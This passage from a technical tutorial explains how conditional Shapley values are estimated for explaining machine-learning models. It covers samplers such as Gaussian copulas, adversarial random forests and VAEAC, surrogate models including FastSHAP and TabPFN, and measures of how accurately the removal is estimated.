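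Aas and colleagues choose $\sigma$ with a statistical criterion that balances these two errors. In principle, this requires a new search for every coalition and every explained row, so they also tried one $\sigma$ per coalition size and a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.1.

The method works poorly when many columns are known, because almost no training row is close in all of them. Aas and colleagues found that it worked very well with up to about three known columns and that simple parametric models did better beyond that. They therefore recommend using similar rows for small coalitions and a parametric model for large ones. The simpler nearest-neighbour version is still used, for example by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), who applied it to 12 columns of US census data in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*.

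### Gaussian and copula models

A parametric sampler assumes a shape for the joint distribution and estimates a few numbers from the data. The simplest choice is a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The missing columns are then also Gaussian given the known ones, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\mid S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

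The subscripts mark the blocks of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the known and missing columns. In the running example, the formulas give a conditional mean of $0.8\times2=1.6$ and a conditional variance of $1-0.8^2=0.36$. The same estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ is used for all coalitions, so each one needs only some matrix algebra. Ten columns require estimating only 65 numbers, so the method works with little data.

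Real columns are often far from Gaussian, so a Gaussian sampler may produce a negative income or 1.7 children. It also assumes that the spread of the missing values doesn't depend on the known values. Incomes vary much more among 50-year-olds than among 19-year-olds, but the sampler gives both groups the same spread.

A Gaussian copula fixes part of this by modeling each column's distribution separately from the dependence between columns. It converts every value to its percentile, then to the corresponding standard normal value, so an income at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. It draws the missing columns with the Gaussian formulas and converts the results back to the original units. The draws therefore stay within the range of the observed values, however skewed a column is.

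The dependence is still Gaussian, and *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) describes this model as very flexible for the individual columns but quite restrictive in the dependence it can capture. For example, average temperature is highest near the equator and falls towards both poles, so its correlation with latitude is close to zero in a balanced sample of places. A Gaussian copula would treat the two columns as unrelated and sample tropical temperatures for the North Pole.

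Vine copulas relax the assumption by building the joint distribution from pairs of columns, each pair with its own form of dependence. The number of steps per draw grows with the square of the number of columns. Gnasso also shows that choosing the wrong copula biases the dataset-wide importance scores by an amount at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true copula and the best one in the chosen family. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The bound is small when the family is nearly right, but an analyst can't use it to check this because the true copula is unknown.

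### Trees and forests

In 2020, Redelmeier and colleagues proposed conditional inference trees for tables that mix numbers and categories. For a given coalition, the tree repeatedly splits the training rows on a known column wherever a statistical test shows that the missing columns differ between the two sides. To complete a row, the sampler follows the splits to a final group, called a leaf, and copies the missing values from a random training row in that group.

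The copied values are consistent with each other because they come from one real row, and categorical columns need no special treatment. But the sampler ignores differences between people in the same leaf. If a leaf covers ages 18 to 25, an 18-year-old may receive a 25-year-old's salary. Every coalition also needs its own tree, so fitting the trees becomes slow as columns are added.

An adversarial random forest, which Watson and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one fit. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, describe how it works. The algorithm first shuffles each column separately to make fake rows in which the columns are unrelated. It then trains a random forest to tell real rows from fake ones. The forest can do this only by splitting on patterns that link the columns, such as the fact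 that husbands are married. Next, the algorithm makes better fakes by drawing each column separately within a leaf, and trains a new forest on those. It stops when the forest does no better than guessing. At that point the columns should be roughly independent within each leaf, which gives a simple formula for the joint distribution:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{\ell}\pi_\ell\prod_j \hat p_{\ell j}(x_j).$$

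Here $\pi_\ell$ is the weight of leaf $\ell$, based on its share of the real data, and $\hat p_{\ell j}$ is the distribution of column $j$ within that leaf.

To condition on known columns, the sampler multiplies each leaf's weight by the probability of the known values in that leaf, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose one leaf, mainly students, has a weight of 0.3 and another, mainly workers, has a weight of 0.7. Age 19 has a probability of 0.10 in the student leaf and 0.01 in the worker leaf. For a 19-year-old, the weights become 0.81 and 0.19, so most income draws come from the student leaf. The same forest can handle any coalition this way.

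The result depends heavily on leaf size. In very small leaves the values hardly vary, so the draws stay too close together. Blesch and colleagues found that tests based on such leaves missed some features that mattered. In very large leaves the columns are still related, but the sampler draws them independently, which brings it closer to marginal removal. The researchers present the minimum leaf size as a way to move between marginal and conditional importance. A technical setting can therefore change what the explanation describes without anyone intending it to.

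Random forests also extrapolate poorly. Blesch and colleagues recommend a setting that limits draws to the range of values observed in the leaf. This keeps the draws realistic but rules out values more extreme than those in the training data.

### Frye's masked-encoder autoencoder

A single neural network model can also handle all coalitions. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a row into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the row from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, so one can generate new rows by drawing codes and decoding them.

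Frye and colleagues add a third network, the masked encoder, which has to guess the code from the known columns alone. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a complete training row $x$ and pick a random coalition $S$.
2. The encoder reads the whole row and outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z\mid x)$. Draw a code $z$ from it.
3. The decoder reads $z$ and outputs a distribution for each column, $p(x\mid z)$. Measure how probable it makes the true row.
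4. Replace the columns outside $S$ with −1, a value that never occurs in the data. The masked encoder reads this partial row and outputs its own distribution over codes, $r(z\mid x_S)$. Measure how far it is from the encoder's distribution.
5. Adjust all three networks to increase the objective

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

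where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution.

The first term trains the decoder to rebuild the row accurately. The second trains the masked encoder to match the encoder's output. Many complete rows share the same known values, so the masked encoder cannot match all of their codes exactly. The second term is smallest when the masked encoder outputs the average of the encoder's distributions over those rows, which covers every kind of row that the known values allow, in the right proportions. The last term keeps the codes close together, without gaps that the decoder was never trained on, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

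After training, the encoder has done its job. To complete a row, one passes the known columns through the masked encoder, draws a code, passes it to the decoder and draws the missing columns. In symbols, the sampler is

$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p(x'\mid z)\,r(z\mid x_S)\,dz.$$

The decoder draws each column independently given the code, so the code must contain whatever links the missing columns. If it leaves out marital status, for example, the decoder can produce a husband who has never married. Frye and colleagues used codes of two to eight numbers for their tables. The masked encoder can also blur distinct possibilities. If the known values fit both a student and a pensioner, a single bell-shaped distribution over codes may put most of its weight on people in between. The design therefore allows a mixture of several such distributions, although tuning selected a single one for all four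 datasets that Frye and colleagues used.

That tuning compared the model's actual outputs with the estimates of $v(S)$, so the sampler's settings depend slightly on the model it helps to explain, even though its training uses only the data.

Frye and colleagues based their design on the variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), which Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov introduced in 2019. Olsen and colleagues adapted VAEAC itself to Shapley values. In their version, the decoder also receives information directly from the masked encoder's layers, so the code doesn't have to contain every detail of the known columns. A separate input marks which columns are missing, so missing entries don't need a special value such as −1. The network can also learn from incomplete tables, because it always treats a blank cell as missing and leaves it out when scoring the rebuilt row.

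Olsen and colleagues also changed which coalitions VAEAC trains on. By default, VAEAC treats each column as known with probability one half, so in a table with 100 columns, between 35 and 65 are almost always known. The Shapley formula, however, gives small, medium and large coalitions the same total weight, and the network almost never trains on the small or large ones. The researchers instead trained it on the coalitions used in the Shapley calculation, with the same frequencies. On simulated data with 100 columns and 10,000 rows, this halved the average error of the Shapley values.

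### Mixed columns and rare combinations

Gaussian, copula and distance-based samplers require numeric features. One can encode a categorical feature as several yes-or-no columns, but a Gaussian sampler may then produce values such as 0.6 for married and 0.3 for divorced. The extra columns also multiply the number of coalitions. Olsen and colleagues considered this approach too slow and left the three methods of Aas and colleagues out of their tests on mixed data. Trees and forests can use categories without conversion. The autoencoders convert categories internally, output a probability for each and draw a category from those probabilities, so every completed row has a valid value.

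Rare combinations of known values are a problem for all of these methods. Suppose the known columns describe a 19-year-old who receives a pension. A distance-based sampler either relies on one or two real people or, with a wide bandwidth, mixes ordinary teenagers with ordinary pensioners. A tree may never have split on pensions among the young, in which case it treats this person like any other 19-year-old. A Gaussian model extends its straight-line trends to cases where nobody has checked them. An autoencoder produces a plausible-looking person, but few training examples have shaped the result. In an adversarial forest, every leaf may give the combination a probability of zero, which leaves no weights to rescale.

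Such cases are more common than they sound, because almost every row is unique once a dozen columns are known. But few columns are then missing, which often limits the harm. When an explanation matters, it helps to check some of the completed rows and count how many similar training rows support them.

### Software and the choice of sampler

Most of these samplers have R implementations. Aas and colleagues released their methods in shapr, a package for explaining individual predictions that also includes conditional inference trees. Olsen and colleagues built their VAEAC code to run on top of shapr.

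A newer package, *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), measures how much each column matters to a model's accuracy across a dataset and does not explain single predictions. It offers Gaussian, tree and adversarial forest samplers that can condition on any set of columns. It also includes knockoffs, synthetic columns designed for statistical tests, but these work only when scoring a feature given all the others, so they cannot supply Shapley values. Users can also run the samplers on their own to inspect the values they fill in. In a demonstration on penguin data, the adversarial forest replaced body masses of 3,750, 4,200 and 4,650 grams with 4,298, 3,850 and 3,989.

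According to Gnasso, neither package provides confidence intervals with proven coverage for conditional Shapley importance. Burk and colleagues consider fippy the closest Python counterpart to xplainfi. The original Python package for SAGE, a Shapley-based measure of importance across a dataset, has no dedicated support for conditional sampling.

Other generative models could also fill in the missing columns if they can condition on any set of columns, which a generator trained only to produce whole rows cannot do. Blesch and colleagues chose forests partly because deep generators, including diffusion models, tend to need more computation and tuning. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* instead uses TabPFN, a recent model for tables, to predict $v(S)$ directly without filling in missing columns.

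A Gaussian copula is a sensible start for a table with numeric columns and a few hundred rows, since it has few parameters and cannot produce values outside the observed range. With thousands of rows and a handful of columns, methods based on similar rows or trees can capture patterns that a copula misses. For large tables with both numeric and categorical columns, the realistic options are an adversarial forest, which is easier to set up, and VAEAC, which is the natural choice if some cells are blank.

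The number of columns can matter as much as the number of rows. On skewed simulated data with five columns, VAEAC gave more accurate Shapley values than the Gaussian sampler with 100 rows. With 100 columns, even the version with improved training was slightly less accurate than the Gaussian sampler at 5,000 rows and became more accurate only at 10,000.

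## Training a surrogate model to predict from partial inputs

An attribution needs only one number per coalition, the average output $v(S)$. A surrogate model learns to predict that number directly, without generating the missing values, so it doesn't have to learn how the columns of a table depend on each other as a sampler does.

### The training loop

Frye and colleagues proposed a surrogate as the simpler alternative to their autoencoder. Training repeats these steps:

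1. Draw an input $x$ from the data and run the original model on it to get $f(x)$.
2. Draw a coalition $S$ at random, without looking at $x$.
3. Hide the features outside $S$ and run the surrogate on the rest to get $g(x_S)$.
4. Adjust the surrogate to reduce the squared error $(f(x)-g(x_S))^2$.

The original model stays fixed, so it needs only one run per training row, and the rows need no labels.

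The surrogate never sees the true $v(S)$, only single outputs that scatter around it. It learns the average anyway, for a reason that takes a few lines to prove. Fix a coalition $S$ and write $v(X_S)$ for $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]$. Adding and subtracting $v(X_S)$ inside the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-v(X_S))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(v(X_S)-g(X_S))^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-v(X_S))(v(X_S)-g(X_S))\big].$$

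The last term is zero because, among inputs with the same visible features, $v(X_S)-g(X_S)$ is constant and $f(X)-v(X_S)$ averages to zero. The term $\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-v(X_S))^2]$ does not depend on the surrogate, so the surrogate affects only the squared gap between $v$ and $g$, which is smallest when $g(x_S)=v(S)$. Because the coalition is independent of the input, the argument holds for each coalition separately, and a flexible enough surrogate can reach the minimum for all of them at once.

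In the example with two binary features, suppose $x_2=1$ is visible and $x_1$ is hidden. The original model returns 0.9 for 80% of such rows and 0.3 for the other 20%. If the surrogate answers $c$, its average loss is

$$0.8\,(0.9-c)^2+0.2\,(0.3-c)^2,$$

which is smallest at $c=0.78$, the conditional value. The loss there is 0.0576 and not zero, since $x_2$ alone does not determine the output. The squared error matters, too. A surrogate that minimised the absolute error would learn the median, 0.9.

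For classifiers, Covert and colleagues show that cross-entropy works as well. If $f_j$ and $g_j$ are the two models' probabilities for class $j$, the loss on one input is

$$-\sum_j f_j(x)\log g_j(x_S).$$

Averaging over inputs with the same visible features replaces $f_j(x)$ with its conditional average $v_j(S)$. The resulting sum is smallest when $g_j(x_S)=v_j(S)$. In the example, the loss becomes $-0.78\log c-0.22\log(1-c)$, which is again smallest at $c=0.78$.

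Both results no longer hold if the choice of coalition depends on the input. Suppose a program hides $x_1$ only when $x_1=0$. Hiding $x_1$ then reveals its value. Whenever the surrogate receives $x_2=1$ with $x_1$ hidden, the correct output is 0.3, so it learns to output 0.3. Covert and colleagues identify this problem in L2X and INVASE, two methods in which one network selects features for each input while another learns to predict from the selection.

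### Marking the hidden features

A surrogate has a fixed number of inputs, as the original model does, so each hidden feature has to be replaced with a placeholder. But only the surrogate can learn that the placeholder marks a hidden feature, provided that it can distinguish the placeholder from real data.

Zero is a bad placeholder for a feature that can really be zero. In the two-feature example, suppose training hides $x_1$ half the time and codes it as 0. The surrogate then receives (0,1) both when $x_1$ is really 0, and the correct prediction is 0.3, and when $x_1$ is hidden, and the correct prediction is 0.78. Its prediction has to be the same in both cases, and the best single value is 0.70, which is wrong for both.

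Frye and colleagues replace hidden features with −1, as in their autoencoder, because it is outside the range of real values and so can't be mistaken for one. Another option is to add a mask indicator, an extra input for each feature that is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Any placeholder is then safe, because the indicator shows which values are real. Covert and colleagues used indicators with both images and gene data, filling hidden pixels with zeros and hidden gene measurements with their averages. For census data they combined −1 with an indicator, and found that the indicator helped the surrogate match the original model. An indicator doubles the number of inputs for a table but adds only one channel to an image, so there is little reason to leave it out.

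### Choosing the coalitions

Any method of sampling coalitions works in theory, as long as every coalition has some chance of appearing, but in practice a network fits best where it has seen the most examples.

If each feature is hidden with probability one half, nearly all coalitions contain about half the features, as with VAEAC's default. In a table with 30 columns, exactly one column would be visible about once in 36 million draws. Covert and colleagues therefore first draw the coalition's size, with every size equally likely, and then pick that many features at random. Frye and colleagues draw coalitions according to the weights in the Shapley formula, which has almost the same effect.

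One can also fit a separate surrogate to each coalition. Each model then has an easier task because its input columns never change. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* cites an earlier comparison in which separate models gave the best results quite consistently. But 14 columns require 16,382 models. A single surrogate avoids this, although listing every row under every coalition would turn 30,000 rows of 14 columns into about 490 million rows. Drawing a new coalition at each training step, as in the loop above, makes that expanded table unnecessary.

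### Fitting outputs or labels

The second model could also be trained to predict the true label from the visible features, instead of the original model's output. With the same random masking, it would learn $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$, where $Y$ is the label. Frye and colleagues showed that this equals the conditional value of $f$ if $f$ is a perfect model. The two are not equal in general.

Suppose the original model in the two-feature example is overconfident for (1,1), returning 0.9 when only 70% of those applicants repay their loans. Its 0.3 for (0,1) is correct. With only $x_2=1$ visible, a surrogate fitted to the model's outputs learns to predict $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$, while one fitted to labels learns to predict $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$. Fitting to labels corrects the overconfidence that an explanation of the original model should show, so the resulting attribution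 scores describe the data rather than the model.

EVAL-X, which Neil Jethani and three co-authors introduced in 2021 to grade explanations, is trained to predict the labels from partial inputs. That makes sense for measuring how much information a set of features carries about the answer. To explain a particular model, it is better to train the surrogate on that model's outputs. These are also less noisy, since a label can only be 0 or 1, while the model's output may be 0.78.

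Developers who control the original training can also hide random features while training the model itself. The model then learns to handle partial inputs without a surrogate. Covert and colleagues show that its predictions on these inputs match conditional removal if training reaches the optimum. An outside auditor cannot use this option, and this training might reduce the model's accuracy on complete inputs.

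### Predicting the Shapley values themselves

With a surrogate, each $v(S)$ takes little compute, but a Shapley value still combines many of them. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this computation with a second network, called the explainer, which takes a complete input and outputs the Shapley values of all its features in one pass.

Training such a network would seem to require thousands of inputs with known Shapley values, which are expensive to compute. The researchers avoid this with the weighted regression behind Kernel SHAP. The Shapley values are the scores $\phi_i$ whose sums over coalitions best match the surrogate's values, provided that all of them together add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The explainer can therefore learn from one coalition at a time:

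1. Draw an input $x$ and a coalition $S$, using Kernel SHAP's weights.
2. Run the explainer on $x$ to get a score for every feature.
3. If the scores do not add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, divide the difference equally among them.
4. Get $v(S)$ from the surrogate and adjust the explainer to reduce

$$\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2.$$

In the two-feature example, the conditional values were $v(\varnothing)=0.5$, $v(\{1\})=0.86$, $v(\{2\})=0.78$ and $v(N)=0.9$. Matching the two single-feature coalitions exactly would give scores of 0.36 and 0.28. These add up to 0.64, but the scores must sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)=0.4$. Subtracting half the excess, 0.12, from each score gives 0.24 and 0.16, the Shapley values found earlier.

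Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. On three of them, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs per input to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP's explainer, and the fastest sampling method needed 200 to 500. The reference values came from running Kernel SHAP to convergence on the same surrogate, so the comparison measures the error the explainer adds but not the error already in the surrogate.

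The time savings were larger for images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took 7.7 hours with the same kind of surrogate. Training FastSHAP took 11.6 hours, so it saves time overall only when there are more than about 1,500 images to explain. It is therefore suitable for a service that explains every prediction, but not for an analyst who needs to explain only ten.

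The researchers also removed image regions in order of importance and tracked how often the classifier kept its original answer. On CIFAR-10, the area under this curve was 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.52 for GradCAM, a popular gradient-based method (lower is better). On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, they nearly tied, at 0.51 and 0.52. When the researchers started from nothing and added the most important regions first, Kernel SHAP with the surrogate did better than FastSHAP, scoring 0.86 against 0.78 on CIFAR-10 (higher is better). The classifier in these tests was, much like the surrogate, a model trained on masked images to imitate the original. This may have favoured methods that explain a surrogate over those, such as GradCAM, that explain the original network.

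FastSHAP does not require conditional removal. The researchers also trained explainers with marginal and baseline removal on one of the tabular datasets, and these reduced computation by a similar amount. An organisation can therefore get fast explanations with whichever removal rule suits its purpose, although marginal removal slows training because each $v(S)$ requires many model runs.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) applies the same two-stage design to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. A transformer can leave patches out of its calculations, so the surrogate needs no placeholder pixels. The surrogate is a copy of the classifier, trained further on images with random patches missing. A separate explainer then learns to output a Shapley value for each patch, again without known values to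 learn from. This method, ViT Shapley, beat various attention-based and gradient-based methods on several measures of accuracy. The comparison with attention matters because many people explain transformers by plotting their attention weights, which show how the network combines patches but not how much each patch changes the output.

### A risk score for heart patients

*A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (Hu, Lui and colleagues, 2023) uses FastSHAP to explain CShock, a hospital warning system that updates each patient's risk every hour in cardiac intensive care. In cardiogenic shock, the heart suddenly fails to pump enough blood, and 30% to 50% of patients die. The researchers trained CShock on 1,500 patients, 204 of whom developed the condition, and applied FastSHAP to a version with 70 features.

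Heart rate was the most important feature, and a fast heart rate raised the risk score. Admission for heart failure also raised it, while admission for one type of heart attack lowered it. Lactate, which doctors commonly measure in the blood to judge the severity of shock, was not among the top ten. The researchers suggest that other features already carried most of its information.

Hu and colleagues trained their surrogate with the same loss as CShock, which uses patients' actual outcomes, whereas a standard surrogate is trained to match the original model's scores. The ranking therefore describes which measurements help to predict shock. CShock itself may weigh them differently, so the ranking may not explain to a doctor why the alarm went off.

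They also hid each feature half the time. If they did so independently for each feature, fewer than one coalition in a billion would contain ten or fewer of the 70 features. Yet the surrogate separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well with only the top ten features as with more. Networks can evidently generalise to coalition sizes that were very rare in training, though ranking patients correctly is easier than estimating $v(S)$ accurately.

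Hospital records already have gaps, so features hidden for the explanation must be marked differently from measurements that were never taken. CShock flags a measurement with a 1 if it is missing and a 0 if it is present. The surrogate sets hidden features to zero and flags them with −1.

### TabPFN as a ready-made surrogate

TabPFN is a transformer that its developers trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables. To use it, one supplies a table of example rows with their answers, called the context, along with the rows to predict. It returns the predictions in one pass without any further training. If the answers in the context are the outputs of the model being explained, TabPFN works as a surrogate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests three ways to set this up:

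- **Separate:** for each coalition, the context contains only the visible columns. This is the one-model-per-coalition approach without the training.
- **Direct:** the context contains the complete table, and only the rows to predict have blank cells. TabPFN has to deal with the blanks using its built-in treatment of missing data.
- **Augmented:** the context contains rows with blanks too, in a block for each coalition, so that TabPFN has examples of every pattern of gaps.

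The separate set-up did best overall and beat every other method on three of the five real datasets. The direct set-up was among the worst. The researchers think this is because the synthetic tables TabPFN was trained on rarely had whole columns missing, so it had not learned to handle such gaps.

The augmented set-up was much better than the direct one, but the size of the context limits it. A context of at most 50,000 rows can hold 197 examples of each coalition with eight features, but only three with 14 features. The researchers therefore also tried a separate context for each coalition size, which improved the results. With 14 features and seven visible, each context can hold about 15 examples per coalition.

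TabPFN was weaker when the original model was a random forest, whose output jumps at thresholds. The researchers recommend a surrogate that resembles the original model, such as a tree-based surrogate for a random forest. This is common in image studies, where the surrogate often has the same architecture as the classifier it imitates.

### Objections to surrogates

The most practical objection is that each model requires training a new surrogate, while one infiller would work for all of them. Yeh and colleagues add that the surrogate is harder to fit than the original model because it has to handle every subset of every input.

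The amount of computation needed to train a surrogate varies a lot. Jethani and colleagues started from a network already trained on other photographs, and fitting the surrogate took 73 minutes for Imagenette and six hours for CIFAR-10. TabPFN avoids this training, but the new model must still process the context rows. A surrogate also saves some computation later. In experiments by Frye and colleagues, it needed about a tenth as many model runs as the autoencoder for the same level of sampling noise.

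A more basic worry is that the surrogate is a second black box. If it doesn't use a feature that the original model uses, the scores will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the scores alone. On complete inputs, the surrogate should agree with the original model, and any gap is easy to measure. With one visible feature, its predictions should be close to the original model's average output over rows with similar values of that feature. Most coalitions lie between these extremes and have few matching rows for comparison.

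Yeh and colleagues found that someone can change the explanation by altering the surrogate's training objective, even while the surrogate's overall error stays low. An auditor should therefore train the surrogate themselves rather than accept one from the company under audit.

Surrogates can also make occasional large errors. In the TabPFN simulations, one version of the model had a small typical error but produced a few pronounced outliers when the features were strongly correlated. An infiller is partly protected from such errors because it averages outputs of the original model, so its estimate stays within their range. A surrogate with unrestricted output can predict a probability of 1.2. Limiting the output to valid probabilities prevents this, but the surrogate can still predict 0.9 where the correct value is 0.3. Shapley values reduce the effect of such an error by averaging over many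 coalitions, whereas a leave-one-out score depends on a single partial input and so includes the whole error.

The most technical objection is that the surrogate learns from a finite dataset, while the proof above averages over the whole population. Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate that fully minimises the training loss returns the average of $f$ over the training rows that match $x$ in every visible feature. With continuous features, the only match is usually $x$ itself. If only one applicant in the table earns exactly $41,327, that income identifies the applicant, and a surrogate that has memorised the table will return $f(x)$ even with every other feature hidden.

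The resulting explanation is useless. Every coalition with at least one visible feature has the value $f(x)$, so whichever feature arrives first gets all the credit. Each feature comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so all of them receive the same score,

$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-v(\varnothing)}{n},$$

whatever the model does.

However, the same argument applies to regression in general. A flexible enough model can always minimise its training loss by memorising the data, and practitioners prevent this by limiting its flexibility and testing it on new rows. Frye and colleagues chose their surrogate's settings by its error on held-out data, where memorised answers don't help. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate with tightly limited flexibility may not converge to the memorised solution. The theorem is best read as a warning against training a large surrogate on a small table without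 a held-out set.

A surrogate learns only from the original model's outputs on recorded rows, whereas the true conditional average also covers plausible inputs that nobody recorded. If two models agreed on every recorded row but differed on those other inputs, their surrogates would be identical. Infilling could detect the difference because it would run both models on some of the unrecorded inputs. One could add synthetic rows to the surrogate's training data, but making realistic ones requires an infiller.

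## Measuring how well the removal was estimated

Samplers and surrogates only approximate $v(S)$, and on real data nobody knows its correct value. One can still rank the approximations, because under conditional removal the correct $v(S)$ is the best possible prediction of the model's output from the visible features. Frye and colleagues therefore score an estimator by how well it predicts that output.

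### The coalition error

Write $\hat v(S;x)$ for an estimate of $v(S)$ at the input $x$. The coalition error is its mean squared gap from the model's output, over $m$ test inputs and all coalitions except the empty and full ones:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^n-2}\sum_{S}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x^{(j)})-\hat v(S;x^{(j)})\big)^2.$$

The algebra that showed why a surrogate learns $v(S)$ also splits this error into two parts. For each coalition,

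$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\hat v(S;X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\big]}_{\text{unavoidable variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(v(S;X)-\hat v(S;X))^2\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The unavoidable variance is how much the output still varies once the visible features are known. It is the same for every estimator, so the difference between two estimators' coalition errors equals the difference between their estimation errors. But its size is usually unknown, so a single coalition error does not show how close an estimator is to the truth.

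In the example with two binary features, the unavoidable variance is 0.0064 when $x_1$ is visible and 0.0576 when $x_2$ is visible, which averages to 0.032. A perfect conditional estimator therefore scores 0.032. Marginal removal scores 0.050, because its estimation error adds 0.018. Its score is only about one and a half times that of the perfect estimator, even though the perfect estimator has no estimation error.

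The marginal values in this example are exact. They count as errors only because the coalition error uses conditional removal as its target. A low score therefore does not justify choosing conditional removal, and the measure is not useful to an analyst who wants marginal values.

Random draws also add to the score. With $K$ completions per input, even a perfect sampler scores $1+1/K$ times the unavoidable variance. The increase is negligible with 250 completions, but with one completion the score doubles to 0.064 in the example, which is worse than marginal removal averaged over many draws.

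Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The coalition error is in squared units of the model's output, so a model that predicts age in years gives much larger numbers than one that predicts a probability. Papers also weight coalitions differently. Frye and colleagues draw them with the weights in the Shapley formula, so every size counts equally. The formula above gives every coalition the same weight, so middle sizes count most. With 14 features, 58% of coalitions have six to eight features, while only 0.2% have one or thirteen.

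*A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2024) points out a further weakness: errors in $v(S)$ can cancel in the Shapley formula. Suppose a model has ten features and an estimator is 0.1 too high for every coalition except the empty and full ones. This adds 0.01 to the coalition error but leaves every Shapley value correct. If the estimator is too high only for those that include income, it adds just 0.005 to the coalition error but makes income's Shapley value 0.09 too high.

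### Tests with a reference answer

Frye and colleagues compared marginal removal, their autoencoder and their surrogate on four datasets:

| Dataset | Marginal removal | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

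For the drug survey, averaging over matching rows gives the optimum. Subtracting it from each method's result leaves estimation errors of 0.0198 for marginal removal, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate. Compared with marginal removal, the autoencoder cut the error by about half and the surrogate eliminated nearly all of it.

The surrogate had the lowest error on all four datasets, as expected, since its training directly minimises this error. Its advantage was largest on MNIST, where its error was less than half the autoencoder's. Its score also varied less over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, against 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the autoencoder.

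Covert and colleagues compared the resulting attributions instead of $v(S)$. They trained a separate model on every subset of the 12 features in a census dataset, and considered these models the most reliable stand-in for exact conditional removal. They then used several removal rules to explain predictions for 256 people and measured how closely the scores matched those from the separate models.

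The surrogate's scores were closest to the reference on average. Fixed default values and uniformly random values gave scores very different from the reference. Marginal removal sometimes did as well as the surrogate but was usually noticeably further off. However, the surrogate also produced more outliers, so its good average does not guarantee a good explanation for any particular person. The reference may favour the surrogate slightly, because both use models trained to predict from the visible columns.

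Simulated data allow a stricter test because every conditional distribution is known. Olsen and colleagues drew eight features from a multivariate normal distribution in which features $k$ places apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 0.9. The functions to be learned ranged from a linear one to several with curved effects and interactions. The researchers fitted models to 1,000 rows and explained their predictions for 250 others. They then measured each method's average error against the true Shapley values, which they could compute as precisely as they liked.

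Samplers that assumed a Gaussian or similar shape were the most accurate in most settings, as expected for Gaussian data. On data from a skewed distribution with heavy tails, the Gaussian sampler did worse, and the autoencoder VAEAC was generally second to a sampler that assumed the correct distribution.

Fitting a separate regression to each coalition worked better as the correlations rose, because the visible features then determine more of the output. Marginal removal did well with independent features but was often the worst method when the features were strongly correlated. It compared better with the other methods when there were only 100 training rows, probably because it is hard to estimate how the features depend on each other from so few rows.

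In these simulations, the coalition error increased roughly linearly with the error in the Shapley values, and the two gave similar rankings. So although errors can cancel, this does not seem to distort comparisons much in practice. The same inputs tended to be hard for every method, and they were often at the edges of the data.

The methods also differed greatly in speed. On one task, the Gaussian sampler needed almost 16 million model runs and took 37 minutes of processor time to produce 250 explanations, or about nine seconds each. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves that are each applied to a weighted sum of the features, was much faster. Fitting one regression per coalition took 100 seconds, and computing all 250 explanations then took half a second. The gap depends on the model being explained, since the same number of runs of a linear model takes only about three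 seconds.

The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers tuned many of the regression methods but left the samplers at their default settings.

### TabPFN on real tables

In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen added TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, to this comparison in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. They repeated the hardest type of simulation, in which the data came from

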